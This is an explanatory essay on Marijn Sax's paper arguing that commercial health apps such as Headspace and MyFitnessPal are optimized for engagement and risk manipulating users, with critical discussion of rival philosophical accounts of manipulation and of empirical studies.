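# Marijn Sax's "Optimization of what?": health apps, user engagement and manipulation

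## What is the paper about, and what does it say health apps optimize?

Marijn Sax's *Optimization of what?* (2021) is a philosophical article about commercial health apps such as MyFitnessPal (a calorie counter), Fitbit (the companion to a wearable activity tracker) and Headspace (guided meditation), each of which has tens of millions of users. Sax argues that companies mostly optimize these apps for engagement, which is how often, how long and how intensively people use them. Users would expect the apps to be optimized for health, because companies offer them as help with eating, exercise or stress. Companies want engagement because it leads to conversion, the industry's term for turning users into users who bring in money. Sax also argues, using an account of manipulation with four conditions, that running an app this way risks manipulating its users.

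Sax wrote the article as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. According to his staff page, he is now an assistant professor there, with a background in political science, philosophy and law. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the article online on 3 January 2021 and in its September 2021 issue (volume 23, issue 3, pages 345–361).

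Sax deals only with the big commercial apps that sell "healthy lifestyle" and wellness services to the general public, a narrower scope than the subtitle, "For-profit health apps as manipulative digital environments", might suggest. He leaves out non-profit apps and medical apps that developers build for a specific condition, often together with academic hospitals. He doesn't object to profit as such, and he grants that these apps can help people. He criticizes the enthusiasm of developers, insurers and bodies such as the European Commission and the World Health Organization, who present health apps as tools of empowerment and rarely ask what the companies behind them are trying to maximize.

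### Optimization systems

Sax takes the term "optimization system" from a 2018 paper by Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues. It means a service that its operators continually measure, test and adjust to raise a chosen quantity. Seda Gürses, one of Overdorf's co-authors, explains the idea in Phenomenal World's *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019) by comparing two kinds of software. People once bought Microsoft Word in a box, and whatever they did with it stayed on their own machine. The developers had to commit to a fixed version. With a service like Google Docs, the company records every interaction and uses the records to decide what to change next.

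This has two consequences that matter for Sax's argument. First, someone has to choose the quantity to optimize, and the system will pursue it whether or not it is what the user came for. Second, operators optimize over whole populations. Overdorf points out in the same interview that when a system pursues one goal across many people, some lose out. A reminder that brings most users back to a diet app can still be bad for a particular person.

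### From revenue to engagement

Why would a company that sells help with health pick engagement? Sax's answer starts from the ways an app can earn money. Apple and Google publish advice on this for developers, and from their pages and his own observation he draws up five revenue models, most of which a company can combine:

- **One-time fee:** the user pays once to install the app.
- **Advertising:** the company sells space in the app. Google recommends native advertising, which Google's *The No Nonsense Guide to Native Ads* describes as ads that match the look and feel of the content around them.
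- **In-app purchases:** the user buys products, extra content or extra features from inside the app.
- **Subscriptions:** the user pays a recurring fee for the whole app or for part of it.
- **Data:** the company sells or otherwise profits from what it knows about its users. Neither Apple nor Google lists this one. Sax adds it because MyFitnessPal told job applicants that it had "the largest database of human eating habits in the world", and because *Forbes* reported that health care providers and researchers could get access through a formal partnership.

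Sax says that in all five cases, more active users means more potential income. That is true, but the link is stronger for some business models than for others. Advertisers pay for attention, so extra time in the app has direct value, and every meal a user logs adds to the database. Someone who has paid a one-time fee brings in no more money by opening the app every day, except perhaps by recommending it to a friend. Subscriptions fall in between. *Choosing a business model*, Apple's current guide for developers, notes that an auto-renewing subscription keeps charging until the user cancels, so a subscriber who has forgotten the app is still profitable for a while. The company needs subscribers to stay engaged mainly because people tend to cancel things they don't use.

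In his dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021), Sax observes that virtually all widely used health apps are "freemium": the download is free, and the company earns money later from advertising, purchases or upgrades. Because the company earns nothing when someone installs the app, it needs people to keep using it. Sax quotes Apple's advice to freemium developers: "The path to monetization is through engagement". Apple still describes successful freemium apps as services that are "continually updated to attract and retain users", and Google tells developers that advertising pays if they can "garner users at scale and engage them frequently". This is good evidence of the incentive, but the advice is for all developers and doesn't show how far any particular health app follows it.

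### How a company raises engagement

Sax then argues that companies have the means to act on this incentive. When Sax wrote, Google's analytics tool for app developers could track 500 distinct events inside an app. A related feature let developers change the app's look and feel for a chosen audience. Developers could also link the tool to Google's advertising service to see which campaigns had brought in engaged and valuable users rather than people who installed the app and left.

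With tools like these a developer can run the app as a continuous experiment. The basic method is the A/B test, in which one group of users gets the existing screen and another gets a screen with a different colour, price or wording. The developer keeps whichever version does better on the chosen measure, then tests something else. In the dissertation Sax remarks that developers usually don't try to find out why a version does better. This seems to be the most important detail in the business analysis, because a reminder might bring people back by being useful or by making them feel guilty, and a developer can't tell which from a count of returning users.

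Developers also start with some idea of what to test. Sax's example is Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* (2014), a manual that describes a cycle of four steps. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user to do something. The action leads to a reward, which should vary, because people get bored with rewards they can predict. The user then invests time, effort or money in the app, which makes a return more likely and gives the company material for the next trigger. Sax sees a similar logic in Headspace, which at the time put a 10-day programme at the top of a new user's screen: someone who has begun a course has a reason to come back tomorrow. (A meditation teacher with no interest in retention might well recommend ten days too.)

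Health apps can make this adjustment for individual users. Sax wore a Garmin fitness bracelet for his research, and one day its app sent him a message that he was on course for only 5,600 steps and should take a walk. Some of these personal messages came with links that he took to be native advertising. He predicted that Garmin's likely next step would be to vary the tone and layout for each user and match the advertising to individual profiles, but he did not say that Garmin was already doing this.

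In the last step of his argument, Sax writes that a company that optimizes for engagement "automatically" optimizes for conversion, because engaged users encounter more of the features and material that earn money. "Automatically" is too strong. Apple warns developers that obtrusive or low-quality advertising reduces engagement and retention, so a company can pursue revenue in ways that drive people away. Google, in advice that Sax quotes in the dissertation, tells developers to track conversion as a separate success metric, which they would hardly need to do if conversion simply followed from use. Sax needs only the weaker claim that engaged users are usually worth more to a company, which gives a company that wants revenue a standing reason to want engagement.

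### The Headspace advertisements

To show that this argument about incentives and tools applies to health apps, Sax examines Headspace, which he picks because it seems the least likely app to fit the argument. The app has a clean, sparse layout and soft colours, and the company said that its aim was to improve "the health and happiness of the world". It sells only meditation sessions. A few "packs" of basic sessions are free. Users can pay for single sessions on themes such as commuting or walking in the city, and for further packs such as "Coping with Cravings" and "Coping with Cancer", or they can buy a monthly, yearly or lifetime subscription to everything.

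Companies like Headspace treat their methods as trade secrets, so Sax turned to their job advertisements. In October 2018 Headspace was looking for a senior data analyst who would "identify key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue", use data to find ways "to drive growth and engagement", and design and interpret experiments. It also advertised for a VP of Growth, who would be responsible for acquiring users, engaging them, converting them and earning money from them. This person should have "a bias towards experimentation" and would be "optimizing conversion and retention". Headspace has since taken both advertisements down, and Sax links to screenshots. (The dissertation quotes an almost identical advertisement for a "Senior *Product* Analyst", in which the key levers are for growth, retention and "engagement", with no mention of revenue.)

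Sax writes that the job advertisements "suggest (but do not prove)" that even a simple and friendly meditation app might be an engagement and conversion optimization system, and he adds that what employees actually do may differ from their job descriptions. This caution seems right. The advertisements are decent evidence that Headspace measured retention and revenue, ran experiments, and wanted senior people whose job was to increase those numbers, since a company has little reason to invent such duties.

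The job advertisements are much weaker evidence for the claim Sax needs, that Headspace aimed "above all" at engagement. Almost any company would emphasize growth when advertising for a head of growth, including one that would drop a profitable feature if it made users more anxious. The advertisements also don't show what the experiments tested, or which results the company declined to act on. Sax also cites a 2017 visit by *Forbes*, which reported that Headspace used data to learn what turns new users into regulars, when people "zone out of tracks", and how to personalize the app to predict users' needs. He says *Forbes* came to the same conclusion as he did. But someone trying to improve the meditations would also want to know where listeners lose concentration. Settling the matter would require internal evidence of what Headspace did when a change raised use but did nothing for users'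 wellbeing, or the reverse.

Later in the article Sax is less careful. He writes that Headspace, "when looking under the hood", is run like a never-ending experiment in getting people to spend as much time and money as possible, and that job descriptions make it "clear" that even apps this simple engineer their whole environment to optimize conversion. He offers no new evidence about Headspace's operations to support these stronger claims. In the conclusion he is more cautious again, writing that popular for-profit health apps "often appear to" optimize for engagement. The evidence supports this cautious version. It allows Sax to argue about what follows *to the extent that* a company runs its app this way, and much of his ethical analysis takes that conditional form.

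### Health-as-wellness

A company can run a game or a shopping app in the same way, but Sax argues that health apps differ because the company can present its pursuit of engagement as care for the user's health. This works better when health is defined more broadly.

The concept of health can be stretched because philosophers disagree about what it means. In the dissertation, Sax contrasts two accounts. For Christopher Boorse, health is the absence of disease, and a disease is a part of the body failing to perform its natural function. For Lennart Nordenfelt, a person is healthy if she can reach the goals that her own minimal happiness requires. Someone with a knee injury that hurts only when she runs is less healthy on Boorse's account than someone with a sound knee, but she may be just as healthy on Nordenfelt's if she never wanted to run. Sax thinks no fact about the world makes either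 definition correct. A surgeon has practical reasons to use something like Boorse's, but nobody in an app store has to settle on a definition, so sellers can choose the one that suits them.

Sax argues that the conception of health that suits health apps is health-as-wellness. He follows Carl Cederström and André Spicer, who describe how the idea of health has given way to a vaguer one of doing well and feeling good, which almost any activity or product can claim to serve. He pairs this with healthism, a term he takes from the sociologist Deborah Lupton for the attitude that puts achieving and maintaining good health above many other parts of life, so that people direct their everyday thoughts and activities towards it. Health becomes a duty that nobody ever finishes. Together, the two ideas widen what counts as health and make people feel that they ought to attend to all of it.

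Fitbit's website told visitors that fitness is "the sum of your life" and "not just about gym time". It added, "It's all the time." This view suits a company that sells activity trackers. Fitbit also said that people should wear its products day and night, and a tracker worn constantly collects more data than one worn only for runs. MyFitnessPal promotes a similar view on its blog, which relates headphones and alarm clocks to health.

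Sax returns to the revenue models to show how a vague idea of health helps apps make money. If nearly everyone has some aspect of their health to work on, more people will pay to install the app. More companies can buy native advertising, which blends in with the health content, because more products pass as healthy. A workout app can sell guided yoga as an extra, and a monthly subscription looks cheap next to the promise of a healthier, happier and better life.

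The evidence here is better in one respect than in the Headspace case, because anyone can check the companies' public slogans. Their motive is still an inference. Sax supports it with a 2015 post by NativeAdBuzz, an online advertising agency, which urged publishers and advertisers to grab their share of the money in people's "extreme desire for health and wellness". The post is evidence of how some marketers thought, but it doesn't establish why Fitbit wrote what it wrote. A broad idea of health also has respectable defenders who weren't selling anything, such as Nordenfelt, who published his account in the 1980s, long before health apps existed. Sleep and stress plausibly belong in a health app. The case for a commercial motive is stronger when the connection to health is thinner, so it is much easier to make for headphones than for sleep.

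## What does Sax mean by manipulation?

Sax wants a definition of manipulation that picks out one objectionable way of influencing people, so that he can ask whether health apps influence their users in that way. He doesn't try to cover every use of the word. People speak of manipulating levers, juggling balls, elections and lovers, and no single definition is likely to fit all of these uses.

Sax begins with the thought that a manipulator uses another person as a pawn. He then uses a scene from old films to show that manipulation involves more than this. A bandit ties someone to a railway track in plain view, so that the driver of an approaching train has to stop. The bandit is using the person on the track, but nobody would say that he is manipulating her, and the plan doesn't depend on anything she thinks or decides. (The driver does have to make a decision, but the bandit influences it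 openly, by leaving no tolerable alternative to stopping.) Manipulation must therefore involve a particular kind of influence on how someone makes up her mind.

Sax places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. A persuader openly offers reasons and lets the other person weigh them. A coercer makes every other option so unattractive that the other person has no real choice but to comply. Both are open about what they want. A manipulator works less directly and "infiltrates" the other person's decision-making. In this account Sax largely follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, but he disagrees with them about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

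### The four conditions

On Sax's account, an influence is manipulation when four things are true of it:

1. It is intentional.
2. It serves the manipulator's own ends, and the manipulator either disregards the target's true interests or encapsulates them.
3. It works by targeting exploitable characteristics that the manipulator knows of, presumes or infers.
4. The manipulator never announces it or draws attention to it.

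All four conditions have to hold. In the dissertation, Sax adds that an influence that meets only two of them is not "a little bit" of manipulation. He requires all four because almost any business meets the first two. A shop, for example, deliberately pursues its own profit through its customers. Commerce becomes manipulation only when the seller also looks for exploitable characteristics to target and tries to obscure what it is doing.

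Even so, the conditions may be broader than he would like. Sax concedes that someone could stretch them to cover an advertising billboard. A company puts it up deliberately and for its own benefit, aims it at the desires or fears of passers-by, and doesn't label it as an attempt to play on them. He answers that a billboard deserves less scrutiny than an app that gathers information about each user and can send a message at any moment. That is sensible, but it means we can't use the four conditions to judge how bad a manipulative influence is.

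The intention condition rules out accidental manipulation. A person may feel manipulated by someone who didn't intend to manipulate them, but Sax wouldn't call it manipulation.

Sax takes the idea of encapsulating someone's interests from the political theorist Russell Hardin. It means serving those interests only because doing so advances your own ends. For example, a gym owner who repairs the showers only to stop members from leaving has encapsulated their interest in working showers. Sax treats encapsulating interests as one way of disregarding people's true interests, since the owner isn't concerned about the members themselves. So a manipulator needn't want to harm anyone, and the target may even end up better off.

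Manipulators target exploitable characteristics because they are fairly sure that the other person wouldn't fully cooperate if asked. These characteristics can be specific to one person, such as a private worry, or common to nearly everyone. Sax's examples of common ones are the needs for love and health, and the biases that behavioural economists have described. A manipulator who knows little about someone can still exploit the common ones.

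Sax thinks that a real manipulator starts with the goal and takes whatever means will reach it. He gives no list of manipulative techniques, and he doesn't start, as many philosophers do, by asking whether manipulation is always a form of deception. He admits that this makes his account messy, because someone who sees other people as instruments may settle on threats, and would then be coercing them.

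### Why manipulation is wrong on this account

Sax treats manipulation as wrong by definition. Other philosophers, such as Sarah Buss and Allen Wood, use the word neutrally, so if a case of manipulation is wrong, something else about it must explain why. In his dissertation, Sax says the choice depends on the project. Someone who wants to describe how people ordinarily use the word will probably end up with a neutral concept, while someone who wants to evaluate a technology needs a standard to judge it by. He also softens his claim there by calling manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations may outweigh it.

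In *Online manipulation*, a survey of the debate, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report a difficulty that Wood raises for views like this. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer. If manipulation is wrong by definition, the answer seems to do little more than repeat that something is wrong. Sax could reply (this is a reconstruction) that the answer still tells us that a company is targeting people's weak spots for its own ends and keeping quiet about it. The reply seems good, but it relies on the four conditions to explain what is wrong, so Sax can't use the definition to answer someone who doubts that meeting all four is always wrong.

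Sax himself argues that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to live by her own choices. He gives two versions of this argument because philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. On procedural accounts, a decision is autonomous if the person reached it by reflecting competently on desires and values that are genuinely her own. A manipulator bypasses that reflection and treats her as an instrument. On relational accounts, people also depend on others for their autonomy. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, for example, argue that we come to see ourselves as capable of running our own lives only if other people recognize us as such. A manipulator has no reason to offer that support and often has a reason to withhold it.

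The relational version suits apps particularly well because people use them for months. In the dissertation, Sax asks whether an app built to optimize conversion helps users see themselves as competent to look after their own bodies. An app could fail to do this even if no single message distorted a decision.

Sax's concept excludes steering a loved one for their own good, because this doesn't meet the second condition. His examples are a parent who says she manipulated her daughter Beth into staying home to do her homework, and someone who says they manipulated their partner Gerry into having sex after a long gap. He says such people act out of care for the other person and do nothing morally wrong, so he considers it a strength that his concept excludes them. The Gerry example seems badly chosen, since the speaker presumably wants something for themselves too.

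Beth's case is cleaner, but it is hard to reconcile with what Sax says about autonomy. If the parent plays on Beth's fear of disappointing her, the parent bypasses Beth's deliberation just as a company might. Susser and colleagues accept that a well-meaning manipulator who gets someone to eat better and exercise still harms him, by making him opaque to himself, although the benefit may sometimes justify the harm. Sax's best reply, again a reconstruction, is that the wrong he has in mind combines bypassing people's judgement with using them, and that Beth's parent does only the first. This is consistent, but it oddly implies that a charity whose health app secretly played on people's guilt to make them exercise, purely for their own good, would not be manipulating them, whereas Susser and colleagues would say that it was.

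### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of the influence, and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They argue that we are constantly under countless influences and don't feel manipulated by most of them, because we can usually notice an influence, take account of it, and mention it when we explain why we acted. If I know that you want me to buy a car, your wanting it becomes one of the things I consider, and the decision is still mine. I can't do this with an influence I don't know about, so I end up acting for reasons I can't recognize. That is why people who find out later feel "played". If the target sees through a guilt trip, Susser and colleagues say, the person who tried it has probably attempted manipulation and failed.

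Sax rejects the hiddenness condition. He imagines a former employee of Headspace's data science department who knows everything about how the company tries to influence its users. She can explain that Headspace has spotted an insecurity about her mental health, worked out when to target it, and is using it to sell her a vaguely related service. Sax finds it implausible that this knowledge makes her "unmanipulable". If the company targets the right insecurity at the right moment, she may well subscribe anyway.

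Sax recognizes that Susser and colleagues can accept all of this. They would say that Headspace can still steer her, but that once she knows about the influence, it is no longer manipulation. Her knowledge doesn't change what Sax considers the most important moral fact, which is that a company has built a system to find out what people respond to and use it on them for its own gain.

The data scientist is imaginary, so she isn't evidence of how often well-informed people give in, though anyone who has bought something while seeing through the sales pitch will find her believable. The example shows that a person can understand an influence without being free of it. This casts doubt on the step from awareness to authorship, because she can explain her decision perfectly and still wish she had decided otherwise. Susser and colleagues can't easily reply that she knows too little, because she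 meets the standard they set. They write that merely notifying people doesn't neutralize manipulation, and that a target would need to understand who the manipulator is, what strategies they are using, and why.

Jongepier and Klenk suggest a better defence that distinguishes between ways of knowing. She may know in general how Headspace works but not be thinking about it when the message arrives late at night, so the influence is hidden from her at that moment. Defenders would have to loosen the definition a little, since she could easily have worked out what was going on. If she is thinking about how the app works and gives in anyway, she is more like someone who eats the biscuits despite knowing better.

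Whether to call that last case manipulation is a choice of definition, which the example can't settle. It depends on whether we want the word to mark the wrong of the target's loss of authorship or that of the manipulator's exploitation of her. Both sides would condemn an app that targeted the insecurities of millions of people without their knowledge. They disagree only about what to call its effect on the few who knew. Susser and colleagues don't think disclosure would solve the problem, and they also want companies to collect less data about people.

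Suppose an app told each user, prominently, that it had noticed her worries about sleep and would message her at night because she was more likely to pay then. Sax's fourth condition would fail, so this wouldn't be manipulation, but it would be the kind of system that Sax says we don't want to be subjected to. If the targeting is what is wrong, why should announcing it make a difference? The natural answer, which Susser and colleagues give, is that a user who knows about the targeting can take it into account. In the dissertation, Sax counts it as an advantage that he needn't say whether the influence, the technique or the goal has to stay hidden. But he still needs to say which of these a manipulator must leave unannounced.

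### Can a company manipulate without meaning to?

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of his examples closely resembles that of the data scientist. Zaire is an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

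Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a car salesman has manipulated a customer depends on whether the customer notices what he is doing. A customer who noticed by luck would not have been manipulated, and we might start to blame victims for not being alert enough. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, since they can still blame the salesman for *trying* to manipulate. Sax's conditions avoid the problem because they describe only what the manipulator does.

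Klenk also disagrees with Sax, at least by implication. He defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if she aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether her method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. By Klenk's definition, Headspace's notifications are manipulative if the company sends them to increase engagement no matter what, even when meditating would do the user good, but not if it sends them to show users that they have reason to meditate.

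On this account, a manipulator must intend to influence people but needn't intend to manipulate them, or have any particular weakness in mind. Suppose a developer's software automatically tests forty reminders and keeps the one that brings the most people back, which works by making them feel guilty. Nobody at the company chose guilt, and perhaps nobody knows about it, so the intention that Sax requires is hard to find. Klenk's account avoids this difficulty, because the company wanted people back and didn't care how.

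Jongepier and Klenk distinguish between requiring that a manipulator be able to form intentions and requiring that the manipulator have an intention with a particular content. Sax is committed to the second, stronger requirement, since he says that the manipulator must intend to make the target a pawn. Ordinary language gives him some support. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologize for manipulating someone and add that you hadn't realized you were doing it. But she also says that manipulators combine an aim with "recklessness" about how they reach it, which is close to Klenk's view.

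We can reconstruct a reply from Sax's dissertation. He argues there that we needn't show that a company meant to manipulate each user, only that it intentionally designed the app in a way it could be reasonably sure would manipulate some of them. He could add that a burglar who tries every door in a street intends to get in through an unlocked one, without knowing which it will be. In the same way, a company that runs tests to find people's weak spots intends to exploit them, even if software finds them.

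This covers a company that looks for weak spots, but not one that just wants the best-performing reminder and would be equally happy with a useful one. The second kind of company may foresee that some of the best-performing reminders will exploit people, but it doesn't intend this, so its fault seems better described as carelessness. We would need evidence to tell which description fits actual app companies.

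Klenk's account also has a drawback, because it counts a great deal of behavior as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons, and parents of small children often don't either. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Sax couldn't simply adopt the account without either condemning much of ordinary life or giving up the idea that manipulation is always a wrong.

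### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that manipulation can involve a loss of autonomy but does not do so by definition. They say the connection is like that between bottles and plastic, since many bottles happen to be plastic, and unlike that between bachelors and being unmarried, which is true by definition. They are criticizing Susser and colleagues, whose account of why manipulation is wrong is much like Sax's.

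Klenk and Hancock's main example is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above all else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped them, and encourages users to reconsider. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon instead. She responds well to reasons and endorses what she is doing, so she is autonomous according to the leading accounts. Yet Klenk and Hancock think she seems manipulated, because the app has gained an overpowering influence over her.

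They also argue more generally that whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, whether those grounds were her own, and so on without end. A manipulator could have interfered at any stage, and a theory that required every stage to be free of interference would make autonomy nearly impossible. This shows that a person can endorse an action and still have been manipulated. But one could equally conclude that endorsement is too weak a test of autonomy.

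Sax's best reply is probably that Johannes isn't manipulating Cordula at all, though this reply is a reconstruction. Johannes sincerely wants his users to be autonomous, so the second condition isn't met, and the app seems to work openly. One can think that an app has too much power over someone without thinking that it manipulates her.

Suppose instead that Johannes sells Breakthrough to a company that keeps every feature because people in training renew their subscriptions, and quietly targets users who seem lonely. Cordula gets the same messages, makes the same choices and endorses them for the same reasons. All four conditions could now hold, but she seems no less autonomous than before. This counts against Sax's claim in the dissertation that a successfully manipulated person is not (fully) autonomous. It is less of a problem for the article, where Sax writes that manipulation "fails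 to respect autonomy and threatens the practicing of it". A doctor who tricks a patient into a treatment she would have chosen anyway has still failed to respect her. Sax could therefore hold that manipulation always disrespects people's autonomy and often reduces it, and agree with Klenk and Hancock that finding out how much a particular app reduces it takes empirical research.

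## Does the argument show that these apps manipulate their users?

Sax concludes that popular for-profit health apps have "serious manipulative potential", but he would call a particular app manipulative only if it met all four of his conditions. He can't check each message against these conditions, because users and apps interact billions of times. Instead, he looks for evidence in the apps' design that companies intend to manipulate users.

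### Finding weaknesses and creating them

Sax argues that a company pursuing engagement will naturally come to target users' exploitable characteristics, because it experiments with every known way of influencing them to see who responds. The Headspace job advertisements don't show what any experiment found, so the case rests on the general argument that if a company keeps whatever brings people back, some of what it keeps will work through guilt or insecurity. That is plausible, though the company will also keep better recipes and faster loading for the same reason.

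The condition is also easy to meet as Sax applies it. He counts the desire for health as an exploitable characteristic, and every health app and every dentist appeals to that desire. He relies on the other conditions to distinguish exploiting a desire from offering to satisfy it.

Sax goes further and says that health apps try to *create* exploitable characteristics. Someone might install a calorie counter to lose two kilos and then read every day that her headphones and alarm clock affect her health. She may start to worry about things she had never thought about, and the company can then sell her something to ease the worry. Sax quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who predicted that firms would increasingly "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born".

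To test this claim, researchers would have to compare users' worries before and after they started using an app, and Sax cites no study that does so. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*, from 2025, provides some later evidence. In one study it covers, almost half the participants said after a month of using MyFitnessPal that they felt more self-conscious about food, body shape and weight, or felt guilt and worry. The review links such feelings to self-monitoring, so counting calories may produce them even without talk about wellness. The finding also doesn't show that the company wanted users to feel this way.

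### Health as a by-product

The companies clearly pursue their own ends. Headspace raised $75 million from investors and Fitbit $66 million, and the sportswear company Under Armour bought MyFitnessPal for $475 million. It is harder to show that the companies disregard their users' interests, because the apps promise to make people healthier and sometimes do.

Sax argues that any improvement in health is "ultimately a contingent by-product" of the pursuit of engagement. The company keeps a change because it increases use, and would keep it even if it didn't make people healthier. In Sax's terms, the company encapsulates users' interest in health. He doesn't try to settle how often the apps work.

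This is a claim about what a company would do if greater engagement did not mean better health. Sax has no internal evidence of a company making such a decision. He does argue that engagement and health diverge often enough to make engagement "at best a very imprecise proxy" for health, and readers can check that claim against research.

### Can people use an app more and benefit less?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this could happen even if a company only wanted to make its users happy. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been unable to stop eating them and hoped the host would take the bowl away.

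In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her thoughtful side gets an average value *v* from each item until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. *W* is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else. Her impulsive side may reach for the next item regardless, with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If she uses the platform at all, then on average:

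- items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that she wants. The second covers the part in which she carries on only out of impulse, gaining nothing and losing *W* on each item. Here is what happens with some invented numbers (*v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8) as the content becomes more moreish:

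| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |

Beyond that point she expects to lose by visiting, so she quits. A company that measured only use would see steady improvement until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only the moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. If the company improves the content instead, use and benefit rise together, but the company can't use session length to distinguish the two cases.

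In an earlier draft, Kleinberg and colleagues describe another way that use and benefit can diverge. Someone who wants to know how to pair her earphones with her phone is best served by one good video, but she will spend longer on the platform if she has to watch several bad ones. Similarly, a food diary that is slow to fill in would increase the time people spend in a diet app.

The model supports Sax's view that engagement is an unreliable guide to what users want. However, it fits an endless feed better than a step counter, and it assumes that users correctly judge whether an app is worth opening, so it can't describe someone whom an app harms for months. The model also makes his second condition harder to establish. The company in it cares about its users and still misjudges what they want, so a gap between use and benefit isn't by itself evidence of disregard for users.

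### What studies of health apps have found

Sax's main example of harm concerns people who have, or have had, an eating disorder. He says it can be "highly problematic" for them to use MyFitnessPal as much as possible. He cites two studies from 2017. One is a qualitative study of how women with eating disorders use weight loss apps. The other, *Desire to Be Underweight*, by Eikey, Reddy and colleagues, explores a weight loss app's online community and how users thought the app affected their disordered eating. For a later study, *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (2021), Eikey surveyed and interviewed 24 participants and asked them to think aloud while using an app. The participants said that diet and fitness apps triggered and worsened their symptoms, partly by focusing on numbers and promoting overuse. This is direct evidence that some people experience the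 harm Sax describes, but studies of this kind can't show how common it is.

Larger comparisons give mixed results. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a systematic review from 2025, includes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which MyFitnessPal users scored 0.91 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than non-users. The difference is large, but people who already worry about food may be more likely to install a calorie counter. Messer and colleagues, in the same review, found a similar gap of 0.94 for calorie-tracking apps in general. They also looked at how long people had used the apps, which is closer to Sax's claim about *more* use. Longer use went with more disordered eating, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. Length of use had almost no relation to how often people binged.

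Some trials suggest otherwise. *Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition*, a 2025 meta-analysis of studies of adolescents, lists a MyFitnessPal trial among the most effective at reducing eating disorder outcomes, although anxiety and depressive symptoms got worse in the same trial. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, an analysis of a 12-month trial, concludes that self-monitoring doesn't contribute to disordered eating when reminders are infrequent, unobtrusive and well timed. Sax could accept that result, since a company that limits its reminders for the user's sake isn't maximizing engagement.

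Trials can also leave out the people he worries about most. Tracking Our Lives, a randomized trial of dietary self-monitoring described in *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, enrolled 200 undergraduate women and excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder or who scored as high-risk.

*Machine Learning Analysis to Identify Digital Behavioral Phenotypes for Engagement* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence here that greater engagement can go with better health. It reanalysed an obesity trial in which women used the diet app Noom for eight weeks and received daily feedback from a clinical psychologist. Among the 37 women analysed, those who did more in the app, such as logging meals and messaging the therapist, lost more weight. The correlation between app activity and weight loss was 0.59 at 8 weeks and 0.52 at 24 weeks, four months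 after the treatment ended.

This doesn't show that the extra activity caused the weight loss. The trial admitted only women who scored high on motivation, the analysis left out those who dropped out, and the most determined women may have both logged more and eaten less. Still, logging meals was part of the treatment, so it would be odd to call a benefit from it accidental. Reading sponsored posts is also engagement, but nobody would expect it to have the same effect.

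Aktas, Cambon and Aromatario (2026), in *Engagement of Users in Digital Health Applications*, review 52 articles and distinguish engagement in general from "effective engagement", which is enough use to achieve the result the user wants. Some studies suggest that infrequent use works just as well as frequent use, and researchers haven't agreed on an ideal amount. A person may also stop opening an app because she has learned what she needed and is carrying on without it, which a health service would count as a success but a company that measures retention would count as a loss.

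These findings support Sax's claim that engagement is an imprecise proxy for health. But he overstates the case by adding "quite to the contrary" to his claim that maximizing engagement with an app like MyFitnessPal doesn't necessarily make people healthier or happier. The research suggests that the effect depends on who uses the app, what they do in it and why.

### What do the apps hide?

Sax's clearest evidence of concealment is MyFitnessPal's blog. The company advertised the app as a simple calorie counter, but the blog took up around 80% of the home screen and published several posts a day. According to Sax, some of these posts were native advertising. "A Day in the Life of a Yoga Teacher" promoted skincare products, a post about music playlists promoted a brand of headphones, and one about giving up your alarm clock promoted sleep coaches and sleep products. He cites research by Bartosz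 Wojdynski and colleagues, who report that most consumers don't realize that online sponsored content is advertising.

Sax's fourth condition changes when he applies it. His definition requires only that the manipulator never announce or emphasize the manipulation. But when he discusses the apps, he says that ordinary commerce becomes manipulation only if the company tries to "obfuscate" its intention and its methods. Almost every business meets the first version, because businesses don't tell customers when they are playing on their fears. The second requires the company to take steps to mislead people. Native advertising meets it, but the evidence on Headspace is much weaker. Sax points only to the app's cheerful, simple design, and a meditation app has good reasons to look calm even if the company isn't hiding anything.

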